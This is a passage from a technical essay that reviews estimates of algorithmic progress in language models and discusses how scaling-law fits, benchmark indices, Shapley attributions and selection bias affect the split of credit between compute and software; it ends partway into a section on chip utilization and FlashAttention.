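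The paper writes each exponent as a constant plus a rate times the logarithm of the year. If this means the calendar year, as the paper's definition suggests, the logarithm grows by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. Raising an exponent from the 0.067 that Gundlach and colleagues found for the LSTM to the 0.093 they found for the Transformer would then require a rate of nearly 5. The fitted rates were about 0.001 to 0.01, and most of the settings penalized large values. The near-tie may therefore mean only that the added terms had almost no effect.

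### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia text says little about how well a recent model writes code or solves mathematics problems. Individual benchmarks don't make a good long-run measure either, because models often master them within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty, and that

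score = σ(s·(capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and s sets how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models tested on different sets of benchmarks can be compared if the sets overlap enough. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, in its high setting, has 2.65.

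The second step relates capability to training compute:

capability = k·ln(C) + q

The slope k is the return to compute with a fixed recipe, and the intercept q (b in the paper) is the quality of the recipe. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δq/k).

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differ in compute but share a recipe. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. With this value, q rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. At the same k, a fixed recipe would need roughly 500 times more compute to improve as much as GPT-5 did over GPT-4.

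The uncertainty is large, mainly because the three families give different slopes. With LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 the result is 4-fold a year, and with LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 it is 20-fold. A smaller k raises the estimate in two ways, because more of the observed improvement is attributed to software and each unit of capability corresponds to more compute. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, but they found no strong reason to discard it. The full range across the families is 1-fold to 50-fold.

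They also tried several other ways of getting a rate from the same data:

- Following the models with the highest q at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.
- Including distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger models, gives about 5-fold.
- Taking k from all models at once gives 2.7-fold for the most capable models and 3.5-fold for those with the highest q. Ho and colleagues think this is too low, because the slope then credits compute with some of the gains from better recipes.
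- A single regression of capability on both compute and date gives 20-fold, but compute and date rise together, so the split between them is doubtful.

A version of the fixed-score method gave estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Comparing GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4 shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month later, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly rate implies a 5^12-fold improvement a year, or about 240 million-fold.

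None of this tests whether the gain depends on scale. With k fixed, a better recipe raises capability by the same amount at every compute budget. If better recipes also raised k, the yearly saving in compute might be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. Ho and colleagues say they don't have enough data to examine this in detail. They would need frontier models trained at widely different compute budgets, and later models trained at each of those same budgets.

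The closest they come to testing whether gains are uniform across scales is to fit separate trends to groups of models with similar compute. If gains were uniform, these trends should be about equally steep. They range from 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year, but both extremes come from budgets between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, so the trends are too noisy to show whether gains depend on scale.

### One rate for every scale

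Two other figures often appear beside these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3-fold from *Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues. *Price of Progress* divides the fall in the price of open models by the fall in the price of hardware. Both figures are close to the rate implied by the 8-month halving time, but they offer only limited support for it, because one is a guess and the other is based on prices rather than training compute.

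The table converts all halving times to yearly factors. Some of its ranges are statistical intervals, and others are the spread between model families or score levels.

| Source and method | Period | Yearly cut in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, AlexNet's score | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, scaling law with year, March 2024 version | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× (95%) |
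| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version, preferred formula | 2012–2023 | 3.9× | 2.1–12× (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version, pooled formulas | 2012–2023 | 3.0× | 1.4–130× (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone*, most capable models | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone*, highest recipe quality | 2023–2025 | 9× | 3–40× |
| Scher, median of score levels | 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–30,000× |
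| Scher, weighted mean of score levels | 2023–2025 | 57× | 2–30,000× |
| Amodei, guess | 2025 | 4× | not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Price of Progress* | not stated | 3× | not given |

The higher figures come from recent models and from benchmarks, which also capture improvements made after the main training run. The increase from the top of the table to the bottom doesn't show that progress accelerated, because the measure changes along with the period. When Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace within their 2012–2023 data, they found a pronounced difference only when they split the data at the start of 2017, and no strong evidence of a drastic speedup. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

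As normally used, the method in every row assumes that the gain at a given date is the same for all amounts of compute. This assumption is built into the formula of the scaling law with the year added, and into the fixed k of the capability index. The fixed-score method can avoid it because each score corresponds to a particular amount of compute, but people need it when they average across score levels or apply the result to larger models.

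Applying the scaling-law estimate to a training run of 10^25 FLOP requires a large extrapolation. Around 80% of the models with known compute in Ho and colleagues' collection used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, so this assumes that their yearly rate still holds at a thousand times the top of that range.

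## Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Compute was growing while software improved, so a yearly rate of software progress does not show how much of AI's improvement came from software. To estimate the share due to each, researchers start from a fitted scaling law that includes the date. They enter an old model's size, data and date, then a new model's, and divide the predicted improvement among the inputs that changed. There is more than one way to divide it, and the resulting percentages differ widely.

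### Credit depends on the order

Suppose an old model has a reducible loss of 4.0. Its successor uses about 1,700 times as much compute, which halves the reducible loss at an exponent of 0.093. It also uses a better method with an 11-fold compute-equivalent gain, which cuts the reducible loss by a fifth. Together the two changes lower it to 1.6, an improvement of 2.4.

If we add the compute first, the loss falls from 4.0 to 2.0, and the better method then lowers it to 1.6. If we add the method first, the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.2, and the compute then lowers it to 1.6. The method gets twice as much credit when we add it first, because it lowers the loss by 0.8 instead of 0.4.

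| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Method first | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.8 (75%) | 0.6 (25%) |

A factor's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. The shares always add up to the whole improvement, and two factors with identical effects get equal credit. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition among compute, data and algorithms, averaging over the six possible orders of these three factors.

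The average is still a convention for dividing the credit. On their own, the two changes in the example would be worth 2.0 and 0.8, which is 0.4 more than they achieve together. The Shapley value subtracts half of this overlap from each. The successor would therefore be only 0.4 worse without the better method, even though the method's share in the bottom row is 0.6.

The split also depends on which two models are compared. Erdil and Besiroglu credited algorithms with 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet50, but only 25% of the improvement from the later ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, where compute mattered more.

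### Sixty to ninety-five percent

Ho and colleagues used the same method to divide up the fall in perplexity predicted by their scaling law with the year added. They concluded that 60–95% of the gains in language models came from more compute and data, and 5–40% from algorithms. The table gives some of the comparisons behind that range, with parameters and data combined as "scaling". The first two columns of figures come from the March 2024 version of their paper, and the last from the NeurIPS version.

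| Models compared | Scaling | Algorithms | Algorithms, NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% | 32% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 78% | 22% | 22% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% | 18% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% | 13% |

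The NeurIPS version describes these shares as illustrative only, since they rest on point estimates from a single formula. That formula has no term for architecture and assumes that algorithms improve at a fixed rate per year, so a two-year step gets two years of average progress, whatever researchers invented in that time. This is why algorithms get only about a fifth of the credit for the step from an LSTM to a Transformer, one of the largest changes of method in the field.

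The fixed rate also affects how to read the decline in the algorithmic share after about 2018. If algorithms improve at a constant rate, their share falls whenever compute growth speeds up. Ho and colleagues favor this explanation because developers began to spend much more on compute around that time. They also considered whether the Transformer was a one-time breakthrough or algorithmic research had slowed, but their test for a change of pace showed no clear slowdown after the start of 2018.

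They also made a rougher comparison based on effective compute, setting the 22,000-fold software gain between 2014 and 2023 against a millionfold growth in physical compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the total, which they describe as slightly under two-thirds. But doubling every six months, the rate they cite, gives only about 260,000-fold growth in nine years, which would lower compute's share to 56%. Algorithms therefore account for 42–44%, slightly above the 5–40% range, though compute has the larger share under both methods.

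### Eight hundred models and one test

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute an even larger role at the frontier. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They adjusted the scores for random guessing and fitted

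ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β·log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score y, which is 0 at a score of 50% and 1.7 at 85%. The period term has one value for each of three release periods and measures software progress that the whole field shares. The developer term has one value for each company, and one for each of three groups of other developers. It measures the proprietary advantage that the title calls "secret sauce". Whatever these terms don't explain is specific to the model.

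Mertens and colleagues found that ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, scored 0.69 higher than models from the first period with the same compute and developer type. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain, so the shared gain is 10^0.877, or 7.5-fold.

The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so 7.5-fold is roughly 3.5-fold a year. They don't report this annual rate, which is calculated here from their figures. It is close to the estimates by Ho and colleagues, so giving most of the credit to compute doesn't imply that software improved unusually slowly.

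The differences between developers were larger than the shared gain. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied within companies. After accounting for the developer and the period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this variation may come from tuning models for particular purposes, and some from errors in the compute figures.

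As a check, Mertens and colleagues also allowed β to change between periods, which would make the shared gain depend on scale. Their estimate of β rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference was not statistically significant. If real, the effect would be substantial. The two values have the same ratio as the exponents 0.08 and 0.10 in the earlier example, where a millionfold rise in compute multiplied the gain by 16. The data are too noisy to establish such an effect or rule it out.

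### A gain that every model shares

Mertens and colleagues used Shapley values again, this time to divide R², the share of the variation in scores that their regression explains, among compute, period and developer. They added the three terms to the regression in every order and averaged how much each one raised R². For all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, and 47% was specific to individual models. Across the samples they tried, developers accounted for 14–34% and shared algorithmic progress for only 3–10%.

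The 3–10% figure is easy to misread because a share of variation doesn't measure the size of an efficiency gain. Suppose a hundred developers release models in the same month, with compute budgets that differ by up to a thousandfold, and all of them use a new optimizer that cuts the compute needed for a given score by a factor of ten. Their scores differ only because their compute differs, so compute explains all of the variation and the optimizer explains none. The split would be the same if the optimizer cut the compute needed by a factor of a million.

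This is a second limitation of fitted laws as a measure of software progress, or at least of the way people summarize them. Just as a uniform gain does not change the exponent, a gain shared by all models of a period does not change the differences among them, so it can appear only as a gap between periods. In this dataset, that gap is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, whereas models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. Because variance depends on squared differences, the smaller effect gets less credit than its size alone would suggest.

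The percentage of variance assigned to each factor also depends partly on which models are included. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. When Mertens and colleagues split those models into halves by size, shared progress explained more of the variance, which they attribute to the narrower range of compute in each half.

### The growth of the frontier

The claim that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each model, they added up the terms of the regression and calculated compute's share of the total, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

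These are shares of a level of performance, not of an improvement, and they depend on where one starts counting. GPT-4.5's compute is 27.6 on the logarithmic scale if we count from a single operation, but 7.6 from 10^20 FLOP. With the published coefficients and without the model-specific term, compute's share would be 94% from the first starting point and 80% from the second. The period term also has a starting point. It is zero for every model in the first period, so none of Llama 2's score counts as shared algorithmic progress, even though Llama 2 is a Transformer built on years of earlier research.

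A share of the change between the two models avoids this problem. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues divide it as follows:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |

Compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, because the model-specific term is negative. The simplest comparison is between the top two rows, where frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold and shared efficiency grew 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the efficiency gain is about 19% of the two combined. Mertens and colleagues do not give that percentage, which is calculated here from the published figures. It is a minority share, but several times what the lower end of 3–10% would suggest.

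Even 19% is uncertain, mainly because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The figure of 10^27.6 FLOP is based on estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, which Mertens and colleagues acknowledge are substantially uncertain. If the figure is too high, the regression attributes too much to compute and offsets the excess with a negative model-specific term. The −1.3 in the table could be a sign of this. It implies that GPT-4.5 used compute about 44 times less efficiently than Llama 2 70B, after adjusting for their developers and periods.

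Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from that website. The best model of the last period is then DeepSeek V3, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. More compute adds 1.5 to the log-odds and shared progress still adds 0.7, so the efficiency gain is about 32% of the two combined. (The total printed in this table doesn't match the two models' scores, so the other terms are less reliable.)

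The estimated gain also varies with the sample. The published coefficients imply a gain of only 2.2-fold for all models from major developers, which is not statistically significant. For the larger half of those models, the gain is about 51-fold, partly because the estimated effect of compute is weaker in the same regression, the same trade-off as in the benchmark index by Ho and colleagues. A 51-fold gain would again be about 32% of the total alongside 5,000-fold growth in compute. That half contains only 61 models, so the difference is a stronger reason to distrust any precise share than to accept the larger gain.

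Mertens and colleagues support their reading without relying on the variance shares. They argue that a shared gain of 7.5-fold and proprietary advantages of up to 61-fold are large, but that 5,000-fold growth in compute is much larger. The ranking held in their robustness checks, which included trying different curve shapes, using finer time periods and removing the estimated models. When they added ten previously excluded reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on compute, but compute was still the largest factor. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute, and that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth does.

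MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary of the study, stresses that shared and proprietary methods matter considerably more away from the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Shared progress and developer-specific advantages contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop.

Compute comes out ahead of algorithms in every version of the growth calculation, so the evidence for that ranking is reasonably good, but the evidence for the "80–90%" figure is much weaker.

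In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) used a different kind of study and attributed a larger share of growth to software. Merali randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do professional tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. Ten times more compute cut it by about 6%, and compute grew about sixfold a year, so Merali attributed 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to algorithms. The estimated effect of compute was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31) and was so imprecise that compute could account for none of the gain or all of it. The 44% would also include anything else that improved over time, such as users' skill with the models.

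### Without the algorithms

These percentages don't measure what would have happened if the algorithms had not improved, but the regression by Mertens and colleagues gives a rough answer for the most recent gains. Removing those gains takes 0.69 off GPT-4.5's log-odds, which lowers its score from 84.6% to about 73%. Keeping the gains but reducing its compute to Llama 2 70B's lowers the score to about 23%. Developers could instead have made up for the missing 7.5-fold gain with more compute, which would have taken about a year and a half at the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates.

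This removes only the software progress since the first period. The regression's constant includes all earlier progress, so the regression can't estimate how GPT-4.5 would have done with the methods of 2016. Some of the older gains were large. Ho and colleagues estimate in the NeurIPS version of their paper that the Transformer alone was equivalent to a 9.6-fold increase in compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or nearly two years of average algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that the change from Kaplan's balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's was equivalent to another 8 to 16 months of progress.

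Even these figures may be too low, because better methods can make additional compute more useful. Ho and colleagues point out that the Transformer may have made it easier to use more compute productively, in which case some of the gains they attribute to scaling depended on the Transformer. With the exponents Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a millionfold increase in compute lowers an LSTM's reducible loss by 60% and a modern Transformer's by 72%. The extra 12 percentage points require both the compute and the Transformer. Developers might also have bought less compute if it had improved their models less, so an estimate that removes the algorithms but holds compute fixed probably understates the algorithms' contribution.

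## Why compute growth and software gains are hard to tell apart

Training compute has grown and software has improved steadily for years, so a model's release date roughly predicts both. A statistical fit can therefore attribute software gains to compute, or the reverse. This third limitation of fitted scaling laws remains even when software gains are uniform and the formula has the right shape. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that developers have usually introduced better algorithms and larger budgets together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

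Compute growth may cause some algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute limits algorithmic progress more than researchers' labor does. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets may drive much of the measured progress. In the earlier example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, compute growth of 4.1-fold a year would raise the efficiency gain about 1.4-fold a year with no new inventions. An analyst who tracked gains only by date would mistake this increase for steady algorithmic progress.

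An illustration with made-up but realistic rates shows how large the errors can be. Suppose that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, and that uniform software gains cut the compute needed for a given loss 3-fold a year. Let S be the compute-equivalent gain over the methods of a starting year, so that effective compute is C·S. Then

ln(L − E) = ln A − α·(ln C + ln S)

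ln S = g·t

where t is the number of years since the start and g = ln 3, or about 1.10. Log compute rises by an average of m = ln 4.1, or about 1.41, a year, with individual models above or below the trend.

### Leaving out the date

Suppose an analyst fits the logarithm of the reducible loss to log compute alone. The fit has no term for software, but software improves as compute grows, so compute's exponent absorbs part of its effect. The standard formula for this omitted-variable bias gives

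α_fit = α·[1 + Cov(ln S, ln C)/Var(ln C)]

The fraction is the slope of a straight line fitted to log software against log compute. In the illustration it equals (g/m)·R², where R² is the share of the variance in log compute that the date explains:

α_fit = α·[1 + 0.78·R²]

If compute tracks the date perfectly, R² is 1 and the estimated exponent is 1.78 times the true value. A true exponent of 0.093 would be estimated as 0.165, which would attribute the whole software gain to compute. If the date explains half the variance in compute, the estimate is 1.39 times the true value, or 0.129.

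The analyst might then look for software progress in the part of the improvement that compute doesn't explain. Dividing the remaining yearly trend by the inflated exponent gives a software rate of

g·(1 − R²)/[1 + (g/m)·R²]

With R² at 0.5, this is 0.40 instead of 1.10, so a true 3-fold yearly gain looks like 1.5-fold.

Testing the fit on held-out models may not reveal that the exponent is inflated. As long as compute and software efficiency both keep growing as before, new models improve about as quickly as the inflated exponent predicts. The prediction is badly wrong only for a model that breaks this pattern, such as a very large one trained with an old method.

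This bias largely explains why Ho and colleagues estimated slower software progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* when they pooled all their models. The pooled slope of capability against log compute was 0.22, which is 1.3 times the average slope within families that share a recipe. Slopes vary too widely between families to show the exact size of the bias.

### Adding the date

The obvious remedy is to add the date to the fit:

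ln(L − E) = constant − α·ln C − α·g·t

This removes the bias, provided that nothing else affecting the loss varies with compute. But the fit must now separate two variables that rise together, and only models that depart from the compute trend help to do so. The variance of the estimated exponent is

Var(α_fit) = σ²/[n·Var(ln C)] × 1/(1 − R²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the log loss and n is the number of models. R² again comes from regressing log compute on the date. The last factor is the price of the overlap between the two. It doubles the variance when R² is 0.5 and multiplies it by 10 when R² is 0.9. The same factor applies to the variance of the date's coefficient.

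Errors in the two coefficients also push the estimated software rate in the same direction. The data show fairly clearly how much the loss falls each year in total, so a fit that attributes too much of the fall to compute attributes too little to the date. The estimated software rate is then

g_fit = (α/α_fit)·(m + g) − m

An exponent that is 20% too high makes a true 3-fold gain look like about 2-fold, and one that is 20% too low makes it look like about 5.6-fold.

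The table extends the illustration. It assumes that the exponent's standard error would be 5% of its value if compute and date were unrelated, and it ignores the smaller uncertainty in the total yearly fall.

| Share of variance in log compute explained by date (R²) | Standard error of exponent | 95% range for a true 3-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7% | 2.2–4.5× |
| 0.90 | 16% | 1.7–9.3× |
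| 0.95 | 22% | 1.4–21× |
| 0.99 | 50% | from no gain to no practical upper limit |

Published intervals have the same lopsided shape. A later Epoch AI summary, which uses updated data for the interval, puts the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues at 3-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 64. It also lists a 3-fold estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, with a range of 2 to 40. Noisy evaluations and small samples also widen these intervals, so the overlap between compute and date may not account for all of their width.

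Adding the date to a fit of the *Rosetta Stone* data can change the result substantially. Ho and colleagues found a compute slope of 0.22 without the date. Their regression on both compute and date gave a 20-fold yearly gain (interval 7 to 40), which implies a compute slope of about 0.12.

### When laboratories differ

A fit that includes the date can still go wrong if some developers have better software than others at the same time. What matters is whether the better software belongs to those with unusually large budgets or unusually small ones. Let u be the gap between a model's log compute and the trend for its date, and suppose that

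ln S = g·t + θ·u

The elasticity θ describes how software quality varies with above-trend compute. At θ = 0.2, a developer with ten times the usual compute for the date has software that is 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as efficient. Since u equals ln C − m·t, apart from a constant, the loss becomes

ln(L − E) = constant − α·(1 + θ)·ln C − α·(g − θ·m)·t

The fit recovers these two coefficients. Dividing the second by the first gives

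g_fit = (g − θ·m)/(1 + θ)

When θ is 0.2, the rate is (1.10 − 0.28)/1.2 = 0.68, or about 2-fold a year. When θ is −0.2, the rate is (1.10 + 0.28)/0.8 = 1.73, or about 5.6-fold a year. The true gain is 3-fold in every row of the table.

| Elasticity θ | Relative software efficiency at ten times the usual compute | Fitted exponent | Estimated yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.3× | 0.5α | 37× |
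| −0.2 | 0.6× | 0.8α | 5.6× |
| 0 | 1× | α | 3× |
| 0.2 | 1.6× | 1.2α | 2.0× |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 1.5α | 1.3× |

At an elasticity of 0.78, the estimated software progress would be zero. Collecting more models of the same kind would narrow the interval around the estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong.

### Whitfill's critique

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) questions the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose formula makes software quality depend only on the date. Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic, xAI and university researchers all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Whitfill keeps the yearly trend but adds a hidden component for differences between developers. He argues that developers choose their compute after seeing how well their algorithms work, for example in small experiments, so compute is probably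 correlated with this hidden component.

To find the direction of the bias, Whitfill simplifies the formula so that only the amount of training data limits performance and the loss has no floor. The fit then underestimates software progress if developers with better hidden software use more data than others at the same date, and overestimates it if they use less. The proof assumes that datasets have grown, that more data lowers the loss and that software has improved. It also assumes that any negative relation between hidden software quality and data use is not too strong (θ > −1 in the notation above).

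Whitfill finds it plausible that dataset size and algorithm quality are correlated across firms in either direction. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because the skills needed to build each tend to go together. But a firm whose algorithms are good enough to produce the leading model with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a larger one.

He then simulated the bias using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection. He generated artificial losses with a known rate of software progress, 0.45 on the logarithmic scale, which he describes as 45% a year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the hidden component had a correlation of 0.5 with log dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill cautions against taking these magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much developers differ. The two estimates correspond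 to elasticities of about 0.25 and −0.25 in the formula above, with datasets growing about 2.6-fold a year (both figures calculated here from his results).

### Is the estimate nine times too high?

Whitfill also offers a rough estimate of the actual bias. Ho and colleagues' fit gives an exponent of about 0.04 for training data. He contrasts this with about 0.37 from experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, which leaves no room for selection bias. Since the exponent is the denominator of the software rate, he suggests that the rate may be overstated about ninefold. (The 0.37 matches the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues' published value of 0.28 would make it sevenfold.)

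The factor of nine applies to the rate of growth, not to the yearly multiple. It would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce a 2.7-fold yearly gain to about 12%. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument" and notes that the studies could differ for many other reasons.

One likely reason for the gap is that the experimental fits include a loss floor, while the main fit by Ho and colleagues does not. Leaving out the floor tends to lower the exponent. Ho and colleagues give this explanation little weight because their exponents hardly changed when they added a floor. But that floor came out at practically zero for WikiText-103, so this was a weak test. They think the range of their data better explains the gap. Most of their models fall where the scaling laws from Kaplan and colleagues and from Hoffmann and colleagues have similar slopes, so it is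 hard to tell from the data which exponents are right.

Whitfill's algebra also implies that selection can't explain most of the gap. The ninefold figure corrects the exponent but not the date's coefficient, and selection would distort both. If we correct both and assume datasets grew 2.6-fold a year, a true exponent of 0.37 would mean that software got worse over time. In this simplified version of the formula, any exponent above about 0.08 leaves no software progress.

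The factor of nine is therefore poor evidence for the size of the selection bias. But the same calculation shows that the original estimate is fragile, because doubling the exponent from 0.04 to 0.08 would eliminate the measured progress.

### Ho's response

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 paper, responded in a newsletter post for Epoch AI. He accepts that the assumption of equal software quality across laboratories is "clearly false" and that the resulting bias could be substantial in either direction. He calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". (Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, though fixing it changed the numbers little.)

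Ho still believes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, partly because estimates from different methods show a rapid decline. That agreement supports the claim only modestly, because most of the methods rely on data from released models, and Whitfill argues that his objection applies to almost all such estimates.

A better argument is Ho's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and greater compute can't explain the difference because both models used about the same amount in training. Ho converts this difference into a software gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, using the relation between compute and scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. Software also improved from one GPT model to the next, so that relation probably overstates how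 much compute alone raises scores, which would make the estimate too low. Training data aimed at such tests could make the estimate too high.

Ho's best guess, which also covers post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 50-fold. That interval is wide enough to allow for a substantial bias, but it is a personal judgment and does not correct for any bias.

### Separating the two

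Estimating the scaling exponent from a source other than the historical fit would resolve much of the ambiguity. If software gains are uniform and the exponent is known, the yearly rate of software progress equals the total yearly fall in log loss divided by the exponent, minus the yearly growth in log compute. Differences between laboratories then matter much less, as long as the sample doesn't drift toward better or worse developers over time.

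Researchers can estimate that exponent from controlled training runs, because they choose the compute and keep the recipe fixed. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. In *Rosetta Stone*, Ho and colleagues used families of released models that share a recipe, which is cheaper but much less precise.

Researchers could also train a model with 2019 methods and today's compute, a combination missing from the historical record. Comparing it with a current model would show directly how much the newer software contributed. Training a model with today's methods on a 2019 compute budget is much cheaper, but by itself it measures the gain only at the smaller scale. Companies have little commercial reason to run the more expensive experiment, since it would produce a worse model than the ones they already have.

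Another way is to collect many models from each date, trained with widely different amounts of compute. The 809 models that Mertens and colleagues gathered span less than two and a half years but differ in compute by more than a thousandfold, so date and compute are much less correlated than in a series of record-setting models. The developer terms in their regression also control for lasting differences between companies, but they don't remove the bias that arises when a company uses more compute on a recipe that looked promising in small tests.

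Economists often handle this kind of problem with an instrument, which here would be something that changes a developer's compute without affecting its software quality. Whitfill suggests looking for one but doesn't name a candidate. A chip shortage might not qualify, because it could also push developers to find more efficient methods.

AI companies may be able to provide better evidence from their own records. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists measurements that companies could feasibly publish, and counts the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns. To avoid the same ambiguity, a company would need to report the compute scale at which it measured the gain and the older recipe it compared against.

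## Software efficiency that a count of operations leaves out

The fourth limitation of scaling laws as a measure of software progress is that they miss some savings in both training and running a model. Developers pay for chips, time and electricity, but a compute-equivalent gain is a ratio of arithmetic operations. Even a company that published its efficiency gains in this form would leave out savings that don't reduce the number of operations.

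### A third fewer chip-hours

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. It falls short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A run with training compute C needs

chip-hours = C / (3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization)

At 30% utilization, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 9.3 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If engineers raise utilization to 45%, the run takes 6.2 million chip-hours, a third fewer. The scaling curve does not move, because the run uses the same number of operations and reaches the same loss.

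The laboratory might instead use all 9.3 million chip-hours for a longer run. That run would perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and with an exponent of 0.093 the reducible loss would fall by about 4%. An outside observer would see 50% more compute and the usual improvement for that increase, and would record the software gain as compute growth.

Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 30.8 million GPU-hours to train, according to *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025). A third of that is roughly 10 million hours, or $35 million at a 2024 rental price of $3.44 an hour. But the remaining room for improvement is limited. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a cloud company's figure of 45–55% utilization for GPU clusters. If that is typical, perfect software could only about double the speed of the same chips at the same numerical precision.

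### FlashAttention: more operations in less time

In a Transformer, attention compares the tokens in a passage with one another, which produces an N × N table of scores for N tokens. The softmax function turns each row into weights that add up to 1. Standard code writes the whole table of scores to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, then writes the weights to memory and reads those back too.

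*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu et al., 2022) showed that these transfers take up most of the time. On Nvidia's A100 chip, main memory delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. The small memory beside the arithmetic units delivers about 19 terabytes a second, but each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of it. The FlashAttention algorithm therefore splits the table into blocks that fit in the small memory, finishes the work on each block there, and never writes the full table to main memory.

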